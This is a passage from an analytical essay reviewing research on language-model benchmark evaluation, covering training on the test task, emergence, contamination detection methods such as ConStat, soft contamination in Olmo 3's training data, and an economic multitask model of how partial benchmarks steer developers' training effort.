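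The measured progress of the field shrinks as well. For any amount of compute, one can ask what the best available accuracy is, and the answers form a frontier on a graph. The researchers measured the area between the frontier of the older models and the frontier of all models together. In direct evaluation, it was 0.18 on MMLU and 0.42 on GSM8K. After equal preparation, it was 0.03 and 0.08, which they describe as a sixfold reduction. (For GSM8K, it is nearer to fivefold.)

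Developers have improved more than their models' preparation for benchmarks. After equal preparation, the newer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters closely matches the older Llama 2 model with 70 billion. Both took similar amounts of compute to train, because Meta trained the small model on 15 trillion tokens and the large one on two trillion. The small model costs much less to run, which is useful progress that a comparison at equal training compute leaves out. The result may also reflect better training. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how best to divide compute between model size and data, training such a small model on so much data should use compute less efficiently. If the small model still performs as well, some other improvement has probably made up the difference.

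Research on training data has a related problem, because researchers often judge a dataset's quality by the benchmark scores of models trained on it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some "higher quality" datasets may simply contain more test task data. They note that the winning dataset in the DataComp-LM competition came from a filter that selected text using a popular fine-tuning dataset as its reference.

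The study also bears on emergence, in which models apparently gain an ability suddenly once they reach a certain scale. Emergence worries people because they cannot foresee such an ability by testing smaller models. On MMLU, the older models began to score above chance at about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on practice questions and retested them at intervals. After 16,000 questions, the point of emergence had fallen to 1.1·10²¹ FLOPs. After 64,000, it was about 6·10²⁰, the scale of a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters, and the jump had almost disappeared. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute now accounted for 95 percent of the variation, compared with 63 percent before the fine-tuning.

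Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier argued that emergence comes from all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, and suggested the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives each answer. On MMLU, the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, but cloze scoring gave a smoother curve. Small models seem to have had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but been unable to express it by choosing letters. On GSM8K, the point of emergence fell from 2.2·10²² to 1.3·10²¹ FLOPs after models trained on 320,000 practice problems. This result is harder to interpret, because so many problems could teach a small model some mathematics as well as the format.

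### Does practice explain the lead?

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a causal claim, that newer models score higher primarily because they trained more on the test task. Nobody can observe the amount of such training, which they call T, so they reason about it with a model of how scores arise. In simplified form, it is

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + noise

Here f(C) is the contribution of compute, γT is the contribution of task training, and ψN is any direct advantage of being newer, such as a better architecture. Fine-tuning is supposed to set T to the same value t for every model. If it does, any lead that newer models still have must be ψ. A model gains γ(t − T) from fine-tuning, because the other terms cancel, so a small gain indicates that the model already had plenty of task training.

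On this basis, the researchers attribute 7.1 points of the lead on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K to task training. They estimate the direct advantage at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of up to about six points.

These figures depend on assumptions that the researchers partly state. One is saturation, meaning that each model gets so much practice that any practice it had before no longer matters. Their evidence is that the older models caught up, but that is also the result they want to explain. If the newer models had a real advantage and the fine-tuning happened to compensate for it, the scores would look the same.

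They also assume that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as task data within pretraining. To test this, they trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by compute and score. It was right 64.6 percent of the time for MMLU and 73.9 percent for GSM8K. After they fine-tuned the older models, its accuracy fell to about 52 percent, barely better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was trained on only a few dozen models and did poorly on MMLU even when the two groups' scores differed by seven points.

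The most questionable assumption is that the terms add up. In the equation, practice has the same effect on every model and does not change the direct advantage. But practice may help a weaker model more. Suppose that one developer pretrains a model on excellent mathematics textbooks and another uses ordinary web text. The first model will do better at first. If an evaluator then trains both models on 600,000 mathematical problems, the second may learn from them what the first learned from its textbooks. The gap would then close, and the researchers' method would attribute the original gap to task training, even though the first developer chose the textbooks without GSM8K in mind.

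One of their robustness checks can be read as such a warning. It compared models trained on English and Chinese text with models trained mainly on English, instead of splitting the models by date. The bilingual group led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal preparation removed that lead too. The researchers take this as confirmation, but a procedure that erased every difference between groups of models, whatever its cause, would have given the same result.

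Fine-tuning does not erase every difference between models. Models trained with more compute stay ahead of those trained with less, and compute predicts scores even better after fine-tuning than before. Some leads also remained on MMLU Pro and MATH, so a gap can survive fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning data doesn't quite fit the test. Fine-tuning could still have hidden a real advantage of newer models in the main comparison, but only if it could supply that advantage to older models and extra compute could not fully replace it.

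Tuning the learning rate for the newer models changed their comparison with older models on MMLU too little to matter. The learning rate sets how strongly each step of training changes a model. At the standard rate, accuracy fell in several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and the Qwen 2 family, so the researchers gave these a lower rate. To check whether the fine-tuning might still have held the newer models back, they also gave every newer model the best of five rates while the older models kept their original ones. The difference on MMLU moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. The check did not cover GSM8K.

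Much of this depends on whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, with a much simpler method. That method adds one fixed vector per layer to the model's internal state, in the same way for every input. Such a vector can't hold the answers to particular questions, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the original model. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 62.0 percent before any training, 74.5 percent with LoRA and 74.6 percent with the fixed vectors.

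This suggests that fine-tuning often brings out what a model could already do. If the same is true of the 56 base models, the older ones already had much of the newer ones' ability, and equal preparation revealed it. But Gröger and colleagues did not test that, and 14 of their 18 models were already instruction-tuned. In a separate experiment, they trained models on arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have taught, such as a letter cipher. When they kept only the part of LoRA's change that was the same for every input, the models retained less of the gain on these rules than on ordinary tasks. The idea that fine-tuning brings out existing ability fits multiple-choice practice well, because an older model has to learn little more than to answer with a letter. Applying it to training on 600,000 worked mathematical problems would be harder to justify.

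The causal claim is therefore convincing for MMLU, where changing the scoring points to the same explanation without any fine-tuning. For GSM8K, the study shows that task practice could account for the lead, but better general training in mathematics could account for some of it too. The experiments also provide little evidence about developers' intentions. In another version of their abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define the practice more narrowly, as including task-relevant data in pretraining, which is closer to what they tested. Choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores falls under the broader definition, but no experiment isolates the effect of that choice.

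### From the base models of 2024 to current systems

The newest models in the study date from June 2024. Twenty of the 56 have training dates after November 2023, and eight of those twenty are Qwen models from Alibaba, so the newer group reflects the practices of a few developers. The researchers needed to know how many tokens each model had trained on and to have its weights for fine-tuning, which excluded the leading commercial models even then.

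Both benchmarks also use short tasks with answers that are easy to check. The researchers could limit training examples to 600 tokens, and fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, far less compute than pretraining. An agent that works in a terminal may produce a much longer record for a single task, and each task needs its own environment and grader. Equal preparation for such a benchmark would take much more compute and work, and the study doesn't show how much training would be enough.

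Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable training data may be expensive or may not exist. They see no problem if developers lack the data too. But if one developer has private task data, an evaluator cannot give its competitors' models the same practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method for when such data is scarce, which uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. For a commercial model, the evaluator would also need the company's permission to train it, and a company has less reason to agree the more it would lose from equal preparation.

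## The view that task training is a form of contamination

Equal preparation deals with task training by giving it to every model, but it doesn't show whether the training improves anything beyond the benchmark. Some researchers think this question matters most. They consider a gain that doesn't extend past the benchmark a form of contamination, even if the developer never used a test item.

### Defining contamination by its effect

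*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as artificially inflated performance that does not generalize, however the developer obtained it. It rejects the usual definition, which depends on whether test items are in the training data, for several reasons. Models now train on so much of the internet that their training data probably includes examples of almost any task, so it is unclear where contamination begins. The usual definition also leaves out inflation from choosing models or settings by their scores, and applying it requires access to training data, which outsiders usually can't see.

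To measure inflation, an evaluator compares a model's score on the original benchmark, D, with its score on a similar reference benchmark. One of the two may be harder, so the evaluator also runs a set of reference models on both, to learn which score on D normally goes with a given score on the other. The estimated contamination is the amount by which the suspect model exceeds the prediction:

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)), where H(x) = F_D⁻¹(F_ref(x))

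Here S_D(M) and S_ref(M) are model M's scores on the two benchmarks. F_ref converts a score on the reference benchmark into a percentile among the reference models, and F_D⁻¹ converts that percentile into a score on D. In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark, which normally corresponds to 37 percent on D. The model scores 72 percent on D, so δ is 35 points. To see whether chance could explain the excess, the researchers repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the models and the questions.

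The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can find:

- With reworded versions of the original items, it finds models that memorized the wording. Dekoninck and colleagues call this syntax-specific contamination and consider it the worst kind.
- With new items of the same kind, it finds models that know these items but can't solve others like them, which is sample-specific contamination.
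- With a different benchmark for the same ability, such as MathQA for GSM8K, it finds models whose skill is limited to one benchmark's kind of item. This benchmark-specific contamination is the closest of the three to training on the test task, and the researchers consider it by far the least severe.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated, and it detected sample-specific contamination in 98 percent of them. The best rival method detected it in 71 percent, even though its thresholds were tuned on clean data that a real investigator would not have.

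Results for the benchmark-specific kind are harder to interpret. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 59 percent on GSM8K, about 36 points more than its MathQA score predicted. But GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning, while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately, and the researchers suspect this explains much of the gap. The experiments that recast ARC questions with lettered options showed that format alone can create a large difference between models.

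A more basic limit is that δ is measured relative to the reference models. If they have all had the same task training as the suspect model, they share its inflation and δ is close to zero. The method can therefore detect a model whose scores are more inflated than its peers' scores, but not inflation shared by the whole field.

### Reworded test problems in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that training corpora across the field have grown so large that they now contain many examples equivalent to test items, often because someone independently wrote the same problem. If so, some of the recent progress on benchmarks reflects the growth of the corpora.

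They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. Like Yang and colleagues, they searched by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with a maximum of 1. They embedded 1 percent of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, then compared these with the items in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, and CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming problems. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read up to 100 of the closest matches for each item in each dataset and judged which were semantic duplicates.

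It found at least one for every MBPP item and for 76 percent of the CodeForces items, according to *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), another version of the paper. The version cited above gives 78 percent for CodeForces. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because the search covered so little of the pretraining data.

However, the standard for a duplicate was broad. When the researchers sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements and shared only an algorithm. Ordinary paraphrases made up 10 and 19 percent, respectively. For example, one MBPP item asks for the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same well-known algorithm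 solves both if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, but a programming teacher would consider the second problem a standard exercise.

Other MBPP items are so simple that duplicates are inevitable, such as writing a function to remove the odd numbers from a list or to find the volume of a sphere. A corpus without equivalents of these would have to leave out most introductory programming material. The finding that all of MBPP has duplicates is therefore sound, but it reflects the kind of items MBPP contains as much as it reflects contamination.

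The researchers also found item-level contamination. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles solved by using clues to fill in a grid. At least 49.5 percent of its puzzles appear word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, although the model's developers filter their data and report a ZebraLogic score. That score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, but the training could also have improved the model's general reasoning.

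### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each mystery is a long story generated from a tree of facts about two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. A new story generated from the same tree is a semantic duplicate. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote worked answers for the training examples.

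The table gives the main results in percent. For models that trained on none of the benchmark's items, the held-out column gives the score on the whole benchmark.

| Training data | Trained half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | TrueDetective |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
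| Similar text from the corpus | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | ARC |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrases with new categories and reordered clues | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar text from the corpus | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** | | | HumanEval |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
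| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text from the corpus | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The model gained about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, whether it trained on exact copies or on new stories. Its score on TrueDetective, another benchmark of detective puzzles, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this kind of narrow gain shallow generalization, meaning improvement that extends only to rewordings of the training examples and to new items from the same distribution.

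Testing on a held-out half of the benchmark can't detect shallow generalization, because both halves come from the same distribution. The MuSR models did equally well on both halves, so an evaluator comparing them would conclude that the gain was genuine. Dekoninck and colleagues used this comparison to determine the true amount of sample-specific contamination in their own test models, and by that measure the MuSR models have almost none.

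ZebraLogic does not fit the pattern. Exact copies helped on both halves, but paraphrases barely helped on either, and the most heavily altered puzzles made the model worse. The researchers suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles, and Opus's reasoning about them, too different from the test. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles during reinforcement learning, so many in the "held-out" half were not new to it. The gain from exact copies on that half is therefore hard to interpret.

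The MBPP results fit even less well with the claim that generalization is shallow. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark of Python problems, by 11.7 points, compared with 7.2 points on the held-out half of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues call the HumanEval gain surprising and suggest that their duplicates were rich enough to require some generalization. For each exercise, Opus had written several solutions that used different approaches, with a comment explaining every line, which is good teaching material whatever its origin. The standard error of each score is between three and four points, so the gain on HumanEval could be partly due to chance, but the smaller gain on the held-out half is even less certain.

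### What the controls rule out

The worked answers complicate the MuSR result, because the model may have learned from them how a better reasoner approaches a mystery. The choice of teacher did affect scores. In one comparison, models trained on exact copies with Opus's answers reached 87.1 percent, while those trained on answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini reached 82.5 percent. Both results were close to the teacher's own score, 91.6 percent for Opus and 84.0 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

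The control with merely similar data shows that not just any further fine-tuning would have raised the MuSR score. It can't separate the effect of duplication from the effect of worked practice on this kind of problem, because the corpus contained nothing like MuSR. Even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. A better control would have been Opus's answers to newly generated mysteries that shared no trees with the test items. The results suggest that these would have raised the score about as much, because the model gained just as much on mysteries whose trees it had never seen. If so, the 20 points come from training on the test task, and the duplication hardly matters.

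The evidence that the gains stop at the benchmark is also weaker than it looks. Olmo 3 scored only slightly above guessing on TrueDetective, which may be too hard for a model of its size to show an improvement. ARC, the related benchmark for ZebraLogic, asks school science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice with logic grids to help. HumanEval is the only one of the three that closely resembles the benchmark it was paired with, and the only one where the score rose. The experiments show convincingly that a held-out half can miss a narrow gain, but they don't establish that training on duplicates usually produces one.

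### From the experiments to real models

MuSR had no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched. This let them control the model's exposure in their experiment, but it also means the 20-point gain can't describe anything that had already happened to Olmo 3. The benchmarks with many natural duplicates were MBPP, where the gains were smaller, and CodeForces, which the researchers did not use for fine-tuning. So the strongest evidence that duplicates are common and the strongest evidence that they raise scores come from different benchmarks.

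The researchers tried to expose models to a realistic amount of contamination. They fine-tuned a base version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the run after replacing 500 of them with semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated model scored 62.4 percent on the held-out half, and the clean model scored 51.0 percent. The gaps were similar for two Qwen models, at 9.9 and 11.4 points, and all three were statistically significant.

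The result for Olmo 3 is less impressive than it first appears, because about half of the final gap comes from a decline in the clean model. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4 percent on the mysteries, slightly more than the contaminated model's 56.5. It finished close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two suspects. The evidence from the Qwen models is stronger, because their clean versions did not decline.

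The dose also seems unrealistic. In a random sample of 100 texts from the 0.1 percent most similar to an MBPP item, about 40 were duplicates on average, which implies 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts overall. The researchers used this rate for MuSR, which had no duplicates. Their appendix reports only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts, but that rate would imply about 140,000. The lower count may cover only the matches that the language model was used to check. If it covers the whole search, the experimental dose was more than a thousand times too high.

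Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that recent benchmark gains are partly shallow but "not that they are illusory". Their evidence makes this plausible, especially because nearly all the filtering methods they found in developers' reports work by matching text. But no experiment estimates how much of any released model's score is due to soft contamination.

### How much exact copies matter

If models often forget exact test items, scattered rewordings are unlikely to have a large effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times. They measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

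At that amount, a few copies had a large effect. The largest model scored 52.1 percent on questions it had never seen and 67.6 percent on those it had seen four times. The effect faded with more training data. When a model with 124 million parameters trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points, but at 15 times the Chinchilla amount the difference was within the margin of error. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions early and then continued training on clean data. After five more Chinchilla amounts, the model had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the effect grows with the number of copies and that models can forget it.

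Larger models also forget benchmark questions they were trained on. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly finished version of OLMo-7B on benchmark questions four times, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of its remaining ordinary training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. Many recent models have trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount of data, so a few copies of a test item early in their pretraining may make little difference.

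These findings seem to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, who compared text-matching rules on Llama 1 and Pythia models and concluded that even one occurrence in the pretraining data matters. They compared each model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the items that had no match. This comparison shows only a correlation, since items that circulate widely online might also be easier. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the largest Llama 1 model was trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, and Bordt and colleagues also found strong effects at that ratio.

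*The Contamination Paradox* attributes such differences to a model's capacity to memorize, which grows with its number of parameters, and its incentive to memorize, which is how much memorizing the test items reduces its training loss. The effect of contamination then depends on the proportion of test data in the corpus, and the same twelve copies make up a smaller proportion of a larger corpus. Soft contamination may not be diluted in this way, because a larger corpus usually contains more independently written versions of common problems.

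Forgetting also depends on a long period of clean training after the exposure. The copied ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training, so no such period followed. Much task training also comes late in development, when forgetting does little to reduce its effect.

These results support defining contamination by its effect. A search for exact copies of test items could flag a model that no longer retains any of them, yet miss one whose last week of training included thousands of similar problems.

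### Teaching or leakage

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree with researchers who see task training as contamination that direct comparisons of scores can mislead, but the two groups classify the same training data differently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider 600,000 worked mathematical problems legitimate preparation. In Spiesberger and colleagues' view, a large set of problems typical of a benchmark may act as extra test data, and giving it to every model would inflate all their scores evenly.

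Part of this disagreement is about whether a score should measure only practiced skill at the task or also reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may no longer be aiming for such general reasoning and may instead hope to include every common task in the training data. They call this a valid position but say developers should state it openly, and they doubt that filling in the gaps between known tasks is equivalent to handling new ones.

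The rest is an empirical question, and it can largely be settled in a given case by checking whether the trained model also improves on a different test of the ability that the score is taken to measure. Under the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, the data taught the ability if the model's gain on the original benchmark is no larger than its gain on the other test would predict. If the score on the other test hardly changes, the extra points on the benchmark are inflation, even if every practice problem was new. The model must not have been trained for the second test, the test's format must not hide the ability, and the model's score on it before the training must be well above chance and well below perfect. TrueDetective fails the last condition, so it can't settle the MuSR case. Evidence from real work would be a broader test of the same kind.

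The MBPP experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its training data was contamination by origin, since Opus rewrote the benchmark's own exercises. But the model also improved on HumanEval, so the data had at least partly taught it skills it could use outside MBPP. The two benchmarks together contain only a few hundred problems, so the experiment would need repeating on a larger set before anyone could be confident that the skills carried over.

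## The view that partial evaluation makes narrowing the rational choice

Whether task training counts as teaching or as leakage, a developer has to decide how much to do, and resources used for benchmark practice can't go to other improvements. According to an argument from economics, a sensible developer will favour benchmark practice whenever benchmarks test only part of what people want from a model, even if the developer never looks at a test item.

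### Paying for one task at the expense of another

The argument comes from the theory of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder but also draws attention away from the other tasks.

Their leading example was a dispute in American education over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to teach the basic skills on standardized tests. In earlier economic models, the worker had a single task, so those models could represent only the supporters' argument.

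In the two-task version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The school can measure only the first, with some error, and pays a bonus of α for each unit of measured improvement. The best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the teacher as effort on that task grows.
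- C₁₂ measures how effort on one task changes the cost of extra effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete, for instance for the same hours, and negative if each makes the other easier.
- r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Together they reduce the bonus, because a cautious teacher has to be better paid to accept an unpredictable income.

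The numerator accounts for the bonus's effect on neglected tasks. Suppose that B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the numerator is 1. If C₁₂ is ½, the numerator falls to ½, and if C₁₂ is 1, it falls to 0, so the school should pay no bonus even though it values basic skills and can measure them. If C₁₂ is −½, the numerator rises to 1½, because a teacher who works on basic skills then finds higher-order thinking easier to teach.

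Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and helpful. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder finds an hour spent on either punctuality or care equally burdensome, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to shift all effort away from care. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on their stated assumption that people will do some good work without a bonus.

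They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. This is the classroom equivalent of item-level contamination. The multitask model describes a teacher who would never give students the answers but spends more lessons on the tested skills.

### From teachers to developers

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this theory to benchmarks. In their model, a benchmark designer decides how much each item counts, and a developer then decides where to put its training effort. Most benchmarks count every item equally, which also influences what developers try to improve. The items' scores are

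y = Aa + ε

- y is the list of scores, one for each item.
- a is the list of efforts, one for each activity, such as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
- A is a table showing how much a unit of each activity raises each score.
- ε is random noise, such as luck in a training run. A second table, Σ, gives the size of the noise for each item and how far the noise in different items moves together.

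The effort costs ½aᵀCa. The table C shows how quickly each activity becomes more expensive and how far the activities raise each other's costs, and the superscript ᵀ turns a list or table on its side so that the multiplication works. The designer publishes the score vᵀy, which multiplies each item's score by its weight in the list v and adds up the results. The developer then chooses the efforts that give the highest expected score after costs:

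a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

Here Aᵀv lists the points that one unit of each activity adds to the published score, and multiplying it by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the effort put into each activity. The expected scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Each entry of M is the amount by which the expected score on one item rises when the designer puts one more unit of weight on another. The entry is large when some easy activity raises both scores.

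Society's own values for the items form a list, w. The weights that bring the greatest benefit, after subtracting the developer's costs and a charge for its risk, are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where r is the developer's aversion to risk. With one item, this becomes v* = w·x/(x + rσ), where x is how easily the item improves and σ is its noise. The designer should start from the item's value and reduce the weight if the item is noisy or hard to improve. If risk doesn't matter, each item should simply count for what it is worth.

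Haupt and colleagues say that cautious developers may avoid investing in items with unpredictable results, but their basic model doesn't produce this behaviour. Neither r nor Σ appears in the formula for a*, so once the designer has fixed the weights, noise has no effect on the developer's efforts. Noise affects only which weights are best, because the designer counts the developer's risk as a loss to society. This makes sense in an employment contract, where the employer has to compensate a cautious worker for risky pay, but a benchmark designer doesn't pay developers.

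The model also gives values only to items in the benchmark. If no item tests an ability that people care about, changing the weights can't give developers a direct reason to improve that ability. The model can still include the ability as a task whose weight is always zero.

### An illustration with two tasks

Suppose that task 1 is in the benchmark and task 2 is other work that people want from the model. Each unit of general training raises performance on both tasks by 1, while each unit of test-specific training raises performance only on task 1, also by 1. The cost of g units of general training and s units of test-specific training is ½(g² + s² + gs). Because of the term gs, adding more of one kind of training is more expensive when there is more of the other, as might happen if both needed the same engineers and processors. These numbers are invented.

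If the benchmark counts only task 1, the developer gains g + s points. It adds each kind of training until the cost of another unit equals the one point it adds, which gives g + s/2 = 1 and s + g/2 = 1. The solution is g = s = 2/3, so performance is 4/3 on task 1 and 2/3 on task 2.

If each task instead has a weight of ½, a unit of general training still earns a full point, but a unit of specific training earns only half a point. The second condition becomes s + g/2 = ½. The developer now chooses g = 1 and s = 0, which gives a performance of 1 on both tasks. The table adds three variations.

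| What counts | Specific training | g | s | Task 1 | Task 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | As described | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both tasks, half each | As described | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Task 1 only | Twice as productive | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both tasks, half each | Twice as productive | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Task 1 only | Doesn't compete with general training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

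The developer never cheats in these cases, and its scores on task 1 reflect real skill. Leaving task 2 out of the benchmark lowers performance on that task from 1 to 2/3. If each unit of specific training raises the benchmark score twice as much, the developer does no general training, and performance on task 2 falls to zero. If the benchmark then counts both tasks, the developer resumes some general training but does just as much specific training as before.

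In the last row, the cost has no gs term, so specific training doesn't raise the cost of general training. The developer then does as much general training as it would if both tasks counted, and the model does no worse on task 2, though it is still better at the benchmark than at other work. The claim that benchmarks make models worse at untested work therefore depends on the two kinds of training competing for a limited resource.

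Transfer can also remove the harm. Suppose specific training is twice as productive for task 1, and each unit of it also raises task 2 by half a unit. If only task 1 counts, the developer still chooses g = 0 and s = 2, because it earns nothing from task 2. But performance on task 2 is now 1 instead of 0. If many different tasks depend on a common ability, such side effects could be large.

Narrowing loses nothing if task 1 is all people want. With specific training as first described, a benchmark that counts only task 1 gives them a benefit of 4/3 at a cost of 2/3, for a net benefit of 2/3. A benchmark that weights the two tasks equally gives a net benefit of only ½, because it rewards work that nobody needs. A company that wants an agent to run commands in a terminal might likewise see no loss in training for Terminal-Bench.

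If people value the tasks equally, at half a point per unit each, the ranking reverses. The value after training costs is 1/3 when only task 1 counts and 1/2 when both count. An average can hide this loss. When specific training is twice as productive and only task 1 counts, the average of the two performances is 2, the highest in the table, but the training also costs 2, so the net value is zero. An average also assumes that strength on one task makes up for weakness on the other, which isn't true for a buyer who needs both.

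### Commercial pressure

In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues consider two identical developers competing for the higher score. They give the winner a larger prize than the loser because they assume that the top model on a leaderboard attracts a disproportionate share of attention, API traffic (use of the model by other companies' software) and later contracts. They present this as a description of how leaderboards work but give no evidence of how large the advantage is.

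In equilibrium, each developer's effort is β·C⁻¹Aᵀv, where β is the difference between the prizes divided by 2√π, or about 0.28 times that difference. The weights are scaled so that the noise in the published score has a variance of 1. Such an equilibrium exists only if luck plays a large enough part relative to the prizes.

A larger prize therefore multiplies every effort by the same factor and leaves the mix unchanged. In the first row of the table, doubling β would raise performance from 4/3 and 2/3 to 8/3 and 4/3. The gap between the tasks doubles, but so does performance on the untested task. On this account, commercial pressure determines the amount of training, while the direction of training depends on coverage and relative costs.

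That conclusion probably understates the harm from commercial pressure, because the model has no deadlines. A developer with three weeks left before a launch can't repeat pretraining, but it can fine-tune on another batch of practice problems. A race to launch might therefore favour specific training even if the weights stay the same. Competition in the model is also wasteful, since both developers pay for training and people use only the winner's language model.

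### An audit of benchmark items

Haupt and colleagues also examined the items in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC), HellaSwag and MathQA. They estimated each item's value to workers, the cost of improving performance on it and the noise in its score. These estimates stand in for the quantities in the model, and the researchers didn't combine them into a set of best weights.

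To measure value, they used WORKBank, a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The researchers grouped the tasks into 24 broad mental activities, such as scheduling work or interpreting information for others. Claude Opus 4.5 then chose the five activities most relevant to each benchmark item, and an item scored well if workers wanted AI's help with those activities. The score had two versions, one for AI that works alone and one for AI that assists a person.

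OLMES matched the workers' wishes poorly. When the researchers assumed that AI would work alone, only 6 percent of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI in both roles. In both versions, 27 to 29 percent fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. Maths items did especially badly. For each of the 52 in a sample of 317, some general-knowledge item was at least as good on both scores and better on one.

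The link between a test question and a kind of work is tenuous, though. One example in the instructions to Claude is a question about when three bells that ring every 36, 40 and 48 seconds will next ring together. The example lists "scheduling work" among the relevant activities because the bells follow a schedule. It seems doubtful that a model which solves this problem is any more useful to someone planning shifts.

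The explanation for the maths result is also hard to follow. Haupt and colleagues say that maths items involve solving problems, which workers value less, while general-knowledge items involve making decisions, which they value more. But the classification combines making decisions and solving problems into a single activity.

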